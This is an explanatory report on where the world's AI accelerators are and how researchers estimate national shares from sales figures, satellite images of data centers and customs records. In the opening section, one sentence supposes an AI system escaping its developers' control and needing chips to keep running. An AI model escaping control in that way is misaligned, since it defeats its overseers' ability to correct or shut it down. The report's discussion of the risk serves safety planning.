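# Where the world's AI chips are, and whose rules apply to them

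## What is being counted, and how much of it exists?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Developers need them for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal values, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller. Its chips are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from video-game hardware. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei has Ascend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute (the combined capacity of all AI chips) to Nvidia.

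A single accelerator is of little use for advanced AI. Operators mount the chips in servers and wire the servers at one site into a cluster, so many thousands of chips can work on one job. In September 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, had computing capacity equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By June 2025 a campus in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic had reached the equivalent of 300,000. Few companies can afford clusters this large. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller firms whose main business is renting out accelerators.

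Governments want to know where the chips are because hardware is easier to regulate than software. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can send it abroad in minutes. Accelerators come from a handful of designers, cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars each, and sit in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A government that wants to keep advanced AI from a rival, or to inspect the people building it, can act on machines inside its borders and on companies under its jurisdiction, but has trouble acting on much else. Safety researchers also want to know, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control would still need chips to run on, and any plan to cut it off depends on which countries host them.

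### The unit

Counting chips one by one would mislead, since a 2025 model does several times the work of a 2022 one. Researchers therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of accelerator sales, uses this definition:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

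"8-bit" is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and Epoch AI chose this length because the leading labs now widely use it for training as well as inference. The choice has little effect on comparisons between chips, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles each chip's speed.

Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's H20 performs only about 15% as many as an H100, so one million H20s count as 150,000 H100e. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export thresholds for China.

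That second figure badly understates what the H20 can do. The export thresholds applied to arithmetic speed, so Nvidia cut that. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's, with 96 gigabytes at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second. When a language model writes text, the chip has to reread the model's values from memory for each new word or fragment of a word, and the speed of that reading often limits how fast it can produce text. An H20 can therefore keep up with an H100 when generating text.

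Prices point the same way. The ratios and approximate prices below come from Epoch AI's quarterly sales table.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Nvidia | 0.32 | $12,000 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 | $25,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 0.15 | $12,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | $37,000 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 | $43,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | $12,000 |
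| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | $4,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | $20,000 |

Chinese buyers of the H20 paid about $80,000 per H100e, more than three times what an H100 cost elsewhere. Part of the difference reflects scarcity, since they could not legally buy anything better from Nvidia, and part presumably reflects the H20's memory, which H100e does not measure. At the top of the range, H100e counts the B300 and B200 as equal, although the B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory and costs more.

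The gap between H100e and the work chips can do is also widening. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li found that 8-bit compute had grown 2.6× in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6×. H100e remains the best common unit for adding up different chips, but it is a poor guide to how many copies of a model a given stock could run, and it tends to understate stocks that rely heavily on H20s.

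Researchers also differ about which chips to include. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario about the future of AI, leaves out any chip with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, which excludes the H20. Epoch AI's table includes about 1.5 million H20s sold by September 2025, but they add only about 220,000 H100e.

### Hosting, ownership and access

A country's share of the total can mean the share it hosts, owns or has access to. Suppose a Malaysian company fills a data center near Kuala Lumpur with 10,000 H100s and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. The chips count toward Malaysia's hosting share because they are located there, and toward its ownership share because their owner is headquartered there. They count toward China's access share because a Chinese company uses them. If an American cloud provider bought the data center and its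 chips and kept the tenant, the chips would move to the United States' ownership share, but the hosting and access shares would not change.

In the first version of the story, the United States appears in none of the three shares, although an American company designed the chips and US export rules may still apply to them. The shares do not measure legal claims over chips.

Access is the easiest of the three to change, because a rental contract can transfer it without moving any chips. It is also hard to infer from ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and how Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. Anthropic and xAI are both American, so the deal did not change any country's share of access. The same contract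 with a foreign tenant would have shifted about 300,000 H100e from one country's share to another's. Epoch AI now keeps separate databases of sales, owners and users, the last of which is *AI Chip Users*.

### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers seldom disclose how many accelerators they have sold, so any estimate of the world total has to start from financial data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation for each chip designer, and the one for Nvidia matters most.

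Nvidia reports its data-center computing revenue every quarter; the total for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on Nvidia's earnings calls. On those calls, Nvidia said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, made up about a third of data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter. Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by its price, using price ranges based on press reports and analysts' figures, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024.

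H20 sales came to $4.6 billion in spring 2025. At about $11,400 each, that is some 400,000 chips. Each chip counts as 0.15 H100e, so together they add 60,000 H100e to the world's stock. Epoch AI repeats calculations like this many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges, to get a median and a 90% interval.

The one good check on this result is a disclosure by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% low, and because each Blackwell counts for 2.5 H100e, the two errors together leave the model short by roughly 0.9 million H100e, or only about 5% of the world total at the time. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the researchers raised their assumed H100 prices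 after a corrected version of the model overshot Huang's number, so the Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than the Blackwell one.

The estimates for the other designers are less direct. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, an American chip company, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google's TPUs. No one publishes a TPU price either, so Epoch AI estimates that a v7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to produce and that a profit margin of about 60% brings the price to about $12,000. For Huawei, it mostly combines outside analysts' volume estimates, and it assumes the Ascend 910C's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed because Huawei has not published the 8-bit figure.

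Two revisions in early 2026 show how much such estimates can change. Epoch AI had inferred from satellite images and company statements about Amazon's data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then announced a figure of 1.4 million. The correction lowered the estimated world total by about 0.7 million H100e. Earlier, in January, new assumptions about when Google switched to newer TPUs had raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

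Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total should be less uncertain than that, because Nvidia's part is the best documented. If Nvidia's figure were off by 10% and every other designer's by the full factor of 1.5, all in the same direction, the total would fall by about a fifth or rise by about a quarter. These bounds exclude designers that Epoch AI does not track, which it believes account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

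### Delivered, running, retired

This method counts chips sold or delivered, some of which may not be running yet. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September were running by then, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to 12 million. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by late 2025, which supports the higher estimate. But Nvidia often books a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before any cloud company receives them, which adds to the lag.

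Unsold stock is a smaller problem. Epoch AI excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered. The difference can be seen when a company publishes both production and sales. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. The TPU figures are less precise because they are based on Broadcom's production.

Retired chips barely affect the total so far. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that accelerators last several years and the stock is young. Its sales table shows about 0.3 million H100e from 2022, and 1.6 million from 2022 and 2023 combined. If owners had scrapped all of these chips by the end of 2025, the world total would have dropped by 8%. Retirements will reduce the total more once the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 reach the end of their lives.

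### How fast it grows

Two growth rates for AI computing capacity are in circulation. Both are based on quarterly sales, though readers can easily take them for measurements of different things. The older rate is 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI presents it as the growth of total available capacity, but the underlying regression uses the capacity sold in each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, gives the newer rate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

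The difference comes from the period each trend line covers. In 2023, when the H100 went into mass production and ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy it, quarterly additions grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. A trend line that begins in 2022 includes that surge, while one that begins in 2024 does not. Signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the accounts it closed in July 2026.

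Epoch AI's sales table adds up to a stock of about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million at the end of 2024, and the estimate for the end of 2025 is 20 million. The stock therefore grew more than fourfold in 2024 and about threefold in 2025. A figure of 3.3 summarizes this recent growth fairly well, even though it was fitted to something else. When growth in additions slows, the stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while, because the old stock is still small compared with each new year's purchases. Then the two rates converge. If additions grow 2.5 times a year, the stock would also grow about 2.5 times in 2026.

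### From 15 million to 44 million

Totals published in 2026 differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to January 8 and includes an estimate that the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. In August, Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), published in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes, reported that more than 60 large sites in Epoch AI's records held about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e.

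Growth explains most of the difference. The January figure was already somewhat out of date when it was published, because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, the difference between 20 million and 16 million. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the total at the end of July 2026 would have been about 34 million. That accounts for 19 million of the 29 million between the two published numbers, about two-thirds.

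The remaining 10 million probably arises because the 12 million and the 27% are defined differently. To reach 44 million by the end of July, quarterly sales would have had to grow nearly eightfold a year, which contradicts the trend Epoch AI published in October. The 44 million is also supposed to be *deployed* compute, which should be lower than sales; with a one-quarter lag, it would have been about 27 million. Liang's 60 sites include some still under construction, so the 12 million may include capacity that did not exist yet, while the 27% refers to chips in use. If about 27 million H100e were running worldwide, a 27% share would be about 7.3 million, and the other 4.7 million would be capacity still being built. An upward revision of the sales estimates after May might also explain some of the excess.

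Extending the same calculation to the end of September 2026 gives about 39 million H100e sold. The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate: growth of 2 times a year gives 37 million, and 3.3 times gives 43 million. Errors in the underlying sales estimates matter more and widen the range to roughly 32 to 49 million. The projection is consistent with a later figure from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists TPU shipments of 2 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026. That is about a quarter of the 8 million the projection implies for all designers, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Of the 39 million sold, about 31 million would have been running if installation took three months, and 25 million if it took six.

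## What do databases of individual sites show?

Sales estimates give a world total but almost no information about location, because chip companies report their revenue but not where their chips go. Researchers have therefore also listed data centers one at a time and added up the chips in each. Two public databases do this, both run by Epoch AI, and the second replaced the first. Several published national figures come from one or the other.

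### The GPU clusters dataset

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 500 clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows, then searched country by country. These searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the name and chip count of any system mentioned, which left about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. The researchers also added machines from the Top500, a long-running ranking of scientific supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for sites in China and Hong Kong. The dataset includes only systems that had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when they came online.

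The file grew to 825 entries, but the country shares are based on only 470. The researchers left out 99 entries that mostly fell below the size threshold, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that were not clearly single clusters, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were only planned. The planned systems stayed in the public file, labeled as planned.

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. For May, Epoch AI put the shares at 74.5% for the United States, 14.1% for China, 4.8% for the European Union, 1.8% for Norway and 1.4% for Japan.

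These percentages are based on 16-bit performance. Measured in H100e, the systems in operation totaled 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, which puts China's share at no more than 11%. The H100e conversion rates chips lower if they lack a faster 8-bit mode, and presumably fewer of the Chinese systems had one.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI compute. Later sales figures support this estimate. The three totals add up to about 1 million H100e, or 15% of the 6.9 million sold by the end of 2024. But coverage varied widely by company and chip type. The dataset included 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It included at least a fifth of all H100s, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China.

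A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If the dataset captured 20% of China's compute and 15% of everyone else's, China's true share was about 11% and the US share was 77%. If it captured only 10% of China's, China's share was about 20% and the US share was 70%. Epoch AI warns that a country's share could easily be off by five points or more, which seems about right. Outsiders cannot check the Chinese data because Epoch AI removes the names and links and rounds the numbers to one significant figure. Pilz and colleagues explain that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been edited or replaced with malware.

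The same data appear to show that China's share doubled from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then collapsed. Pilz and colleagues doubt that these changes were real, with good reason, because there were so few big systems that including or missing a single one could move a country's share by many points. In June 2021 the largest system in the dataset was Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese scientific supercomputer with the capacity of about 6,000 H100s, and the researchers were not sure that its processors should count as AI chips. A year later the largest was Frontier, an American government machine with more than twice that capacity.

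Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, but people still quote the 75/15 split as current. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter from February, labeled the split "2025-26 estimates" and said the United States "controls" 75% of frontier AI compute. The dataset recorded where clusters were, not who controlled them. The world's stock of chips also roughly tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips in use when the newsletter came out had been added since the split was measured.

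### From cooling fans to H100e

The replacement, Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, does not depend on companies announcing their clusters. When it was introduced in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

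Epoch AI finds candidates through news reports, permits, other databases and satellite images. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, apart from three features: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The calculation goes like this:

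IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to 212 MW.

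Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in northern China, shows how Epoch AI uses images to judge which buildings are operating. Globaia (2026) republishes Epoch AI's records as an interactive chart, with the researchers' notes on each image. In September 2025 new chillers covered three of the six buildings and power lines ran to the substation, so Epoch AI counted those three as operating, with 85 MW. A December image showed chillers on the other three. Some of these had snow in their fan openings, a sign that they were not yet running, since warm air from a running chiller would have melted it. Epoch AI counted all six buildings from January 2026, with 169 MW.

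No image shows the chips inside, but Epoch AI lists them as 213,211 Nvidia H20s. That works out to 793 watts per chip, including its share of the power used by other hardware. At about 0.15 H100e each, the chips total 31,885 H100e.

CoreWeave's building in Norway has 42 MW, a quarter of Zhangbei's power, but more computing capacity, at 50,773 H100e, because Epoch AI estimates that it holds 20,096 of the newer B200s. If Zhangbei held B200s too, it would have about 204,000 H100e, over six times the current estimate. Errors in power are much smaller. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it has no direct information about the chips, it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This is fairly reliable if the company buys one generation at a time, but much less reliable if it buys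 whatever it can get.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the researchers behind the clusters dataset, made this objection in 2024, arguing that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that images cannot show chips but defends using them to check construction. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Memphis, found that official timelines did not always match actual progress. The author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this assessment is not entirely independent.

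Power estimates based on cooling equipment can also be wrong. Epoch AI first mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building, which was impossible for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so the cooling model does not work on them, which may partly explain Epoch AI's earlier overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Estimates for the best-documented sites are much more reliable. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, six separate sources put total power at 139 to 190 MW per building.

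### The largest sites

In November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power between them. These are the five largest by compute.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
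| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100e, an eighth of the AI chips the world had probably bought by the end of September. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less work per watt by this measure. The ranking can change within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle.

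Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Outside the United States, the database includes sites in Malaysia, Norway, Australia and China, including Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building.

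### Why the list does not give national shares

Epoch AI's list is good for its intended purpose, which is finding the biggest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI is confident that the list includes most of the record holders from 2024 onward. The list is less reliable for estimating national shares, which depend just as much on the sites it leaves out.

To be included in Epoch AI's database, a site normally needs about 100 MW of planned IT power and must have opened in 2024 or later. A country that spreads its chips over many 30 MW buildings will therefore hardly appear. Sites are also easier to find in the United States, where many local governments put permits online and substations are outdoors. In China, substations are often indoors. Epoch AI partly compensates by accepting smaller sites abroad, but this makes the mix of countries depend even more on its own choices. The US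 share of the database was 100% at launch and has fallen since because researchers started adding foreign sites.

The effect on a national share is easy to calculate:

US share of the world = c × s + (1 − c) × u

The database doesn't show the US share of the compute outside it. With coverage of 44% and a US share of 93% inside the database, the US share of all compute could be anywhere from 41% to 97%. Coverage is also uncertain. Epoch AI put it at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

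### The claim that the United States has 93%

The 93% in that example comes from *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*, a July 2026 note from the Australian investment firm GSFM. The note calls America "home to 93% of global AI compute capacity" and adds that US capacity had more than tripled in 12 months. It gives no source for either figure.

Epoch AI's database is the most likely one. In Globaia's copy, total capacity rises from 4.15 million H100e in July 2025 to 13.15 million in July 2026, a factor of 3.2. This is weak evidence, since the world's stock was growing at a similar pace. The 93% figure also fits, as it would leave 920,000 H100e for all the foreign sites, enough for about 18 sites the size of CoreWeave's in Norway. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) listed 75 sites in early August.

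If that is the source, the mistake would be to treat the sites in the database as all the sites in the world. Counting planned sites would not explain the threefold increase, because including everything the database expects by 2030 would have given 64 million H100e, a fifteenfold increase over July 2025.

The 93% figure for the US share is also hard to believe. At the start of 2025, about a quarter of the world's compute was outside the United States, or some 1.7 million H100e of 6.9 million. By July 2026, roughly 27 million H100e were running worldwide, and 7% of that is 1.9 million. If the 93% were right, the rest of the world, including China, would have added almost nothing in a year and a half while US capacity grew nearly fivefold.

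### The ranking that put the UAE second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100e, the UAE with 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million and South Korea with 5.1 million. China comes seventh with 400,000, behind France and India. TRG, a data-center company, took its numbers from the GPU clusters dataset, so readers can look up the entries behind them.

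Four entries, all marked as planned, make up nearly all of the UAE computing capacity in Epoch AI's file. The largest is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with about 20 million H100e. The file describes that estimate as very rough and based on the announced power and completion year. Two entries are phases of OpenAI's Stargate UAE, one with 250,000 H100e planned for 2026 and the other with 2.5 million planned for 2029. The fourth is a site with 55,000 H100e that the Emirati company G42 was building for Microsoft.

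TRG also counted some plans more than once. Stargate UAE is part of the 5 GW campus, and its first phase is included in the 1 GW second phase. TRG's total for the UAE was therefore 6.4 GW, more than the campus is planned to have when finished.

The US total has the same flaw. Half of it comes from one entry, "Meta $200B Campus Rumor", which Epoch AI had rated unlikely. The American systems operating in March 2025 had 850,000 H100e, about 2% of what TRG reported. South Korea's 5.1 million is a single planned 3 GW project, and India's 1.2 million is nearly all one planned site. China ranks so low because the largest Chinese entry in the file is for only about 100,000 H100e.

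Readers could have caught the error without the dataset. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at about 15 million H100e, well under half of what the ranking gave the United States alone. TRG Datacenters also lists only 188,000 chips for the UAE, which would make each one equal to 123 H100s, when Nvidia's best chip of 2025 was equal to 2.5.

Even firm plans are a poor guide to what will be running by a given date. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centers, it expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. The site was already under construction and belonged to one of the world's richest companies. In November it had 676 MW of IT power, or less than 950 MW in total even with a generous allowance for cooling.

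## What do trade records show about where chips went?

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan, where factories package it by joining the finished silicon to its memory on a common base. Most chips then leave the island on boards or inside servers, and customs officials record the value of each shipment. Epoch AI combined such records with data on domestic production to build AI Chip Imports, a database released on October 27, 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes the result, reporting that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

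The US share has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If the 72% covers purchases through June 2026 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 11 million of the 31 million H100e sold by that date were sold in those six months. That would put the US share of everything sold by the end of 2025 at about 69%. The 75% that 何 cites for the end of 2025 appears to be the old clusters figure with the wrong date.

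China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. Its average chip has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere, because of export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

The 10% agrees fairly well with the clusters dataset's figure of no more than 11%, which lends both figures some support because the two methods are so different.

### What customs records add to a list of sites

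Customs records also cover servers bound for data centers that are too small or obscure to be on Epoch AI's list. A data center in Texas or Malaysia needs imported servers even if no researcher has identified it.

The two sources together give a rough idea of what the list leaves out. Suppose the list covers 44% of world compute and the United States has 93% of the listed capacity, as GSFM's note appears to imply. For the US share of all compute to be 72%, its share of the unlisted part has to be:

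(0.72 − 0.44 × 0.93) ÷ 0.56 = 0.55

So about 45% of the unlisted compute would be abroad, compared with 7% of the listed compute. This estimate depends on how much of the world's compute the list covers. If it covers 30%, the share of unlisted compute abroad falls to 37%. If it covers 79%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the listed American sites alone would exceed 72% of the world total, which is impossible if 72% is the share for the whole US. Either coverage is well below 79% or one of the other two figures is wrong.

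Customs data record the country that chips were shipped to, but not the building, owner or user. Like sales figures, they also include chips that nobody has installed yet.

### From dollars to H100e

Customs authorities do not count AI chips as such. They sort goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly every country uses, and record the value of what arrives under each code. To get from there to a country's compute, a researcher has to do something like this:

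Compute reaching a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production kept at home

H100e imported = customs value × share of that value that is AI hardware ÷ value per H100e

Domestic production matters most for China, because a Huawei chip installed there need never cross a border as a finished product.

Trade records for chips alone are a poor guide to where AI chips went, because the customs code for processors, 854231, covers everything from phone chips to car controllers. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, by the trade-data site OEC, shows world imports under this code falling from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, even though quarterly additions of AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023. The largest importers were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea. The United States reports only $40 billion of chip imports of all kinds, or 3% of the world's, according to the American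 Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025). OEC attributes the low US share to domestic production and to design companies that manufacture abroad. For AI chips, the simpler explanation is that they arrive inside servers, which customs officials classify as data-processing machines (heading 8471).

The server codes cover AI servers along with many other machines, so an ordinary web server can fall in the same category as a rack of B300s. This distorts the count more in some years than in others. Tables from the Federal Reserve (2026) put the world's AI-related imports in January 2022 at 24.15, apparently in billions of dollars. All the AI chips sold in 2022 would have cost about $11 billion at A100 prices, so most of the "AI-related" goods imported that month must have been something else.

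AI hardware probably made up most of US imports of computer processing units by 2026. The United States imported $143.2 billion of these units in the first half of the year, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). If it received 78% of the roughly 11 million H100e sold in that period, the imports come to about $16,000 per H100e. A B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e before adding the server around it, and a TPU v7 about $5,000. A mixture of Nvidia and Google hardware would therefore account for most of the money, and ordinary servers could account for only a limited share. This check is rough because the sales figure is a projection and some AI hardware enters the country under other codes, such as the one for computer parts.

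The price per H100e matters most in the conversion. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales table, $1 billion buys 58,000 H100e of B300s, 192,000 H100e of TPU v7s or 12,500 H100e of H20s. Converting a Chinese shipment of H20s at the price of B300s would overstate its compute more than fourfold. So anyone estimating compute from customs records also needs evidence from outside those records to establish which chips each country was buying.

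Tariffs could also distort the import data. The United States introduced a 25% duty on some advanced logic chips in January 2026 but exempted imports for American data centers. Hsiao reports that this exemption is now under discussion. If the government drops it, importers will have a reason to import cheaper parts and assemble the servers in the United States, and the recorded value of server imports could fall even if the same number of chips arrived.

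### Chips that stop on the way

Many chips pass through at least one other country between Taiwan and the data center. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sends $100 million of GPU boards to its plant in Mexico. The plant adds processors, memory and cases, then trucks $130 million of finished servers to Texas. Mexico records $100 million of imports and the United States records $130 million. Adding up these imports would count the same chips twice and attribute 43% of the total to Mexico, though it keeps none of them. Subtracting exports from imports would leave Mexico with minus $30 million of hardware, because the servers are worth more than the boards. Researchers therefore have to track the chips in each shipment rather than its dollar value.

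Taiwan has the same problem on a larger scale, because the compute that stays there is the small difference between production and exports. Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods from January to August 2026, and data-processing machines made up 33.5% of that (Chatterjee 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*), or about $192 billion. A 2% error in that $192 billion would be nearly $4 billion, enough to buy B300s with more than 200,000 H100e of compute.

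Taiwan exported $24 billion of machines a month to the whole world, or about $144 billion per half-year, which is almost exactly what the United States alone imported. Because Taiwan also supplied Malaysia, Europe and others, manufacturers in other countries must have assembled a good part of the American imports, even allowing for differences between the two trade categories. Mexico is the obvious candidate, since Taiwanese companies build servers there for the US market.

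If a transit hub such as Hong Kong reports its re-exports accurately, subtracting them from its imports would remove most of the chips that pass through it. But goods can wait in a hub for months. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is 1.5% of the 39 million H100e the world had probably bought by the end of September. It hardly affects the US share, but it is about 15% of the compute China would have with a 10% share. Whether these chips count as Chinese, as Hong Kong's or as not yet deployed is a matter of definition, and it could change China's share by more than a percentage point.

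Chips that someone moves secretly after import are harder to trace through trade records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The report also examines who owns Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and was already under US scrutiny. Import records place that hardware in the country where Megaspeed declared it, and would still do so if some of it later left without an export declaration.

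### The Malaysian gap

One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports from it, so comparing the two can reveal shipments that one side did not declare. Juniewicz made this comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

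The gap is in the direction we would expect from smuggling. A smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment of restricted chips from Malaysian officials, whom American investigators can ask for help, but much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since the export restrictions are American.

The gap could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries usually leave them out, but even a 10% markup would only reduce the gap to about $2.9 billion. Shipping through Hong Kong is a better explanation. Malaysia may record a server sent that way as an export to Hong Kong, while China, which goes by where the machine was made, records an import from Malaysia. The server code also doesn't show whether a machine contained restricted chips, or any AI chips at all. Juniewicz therefore calls the data "consistent with"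 about $3 billion of smuggled chips, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

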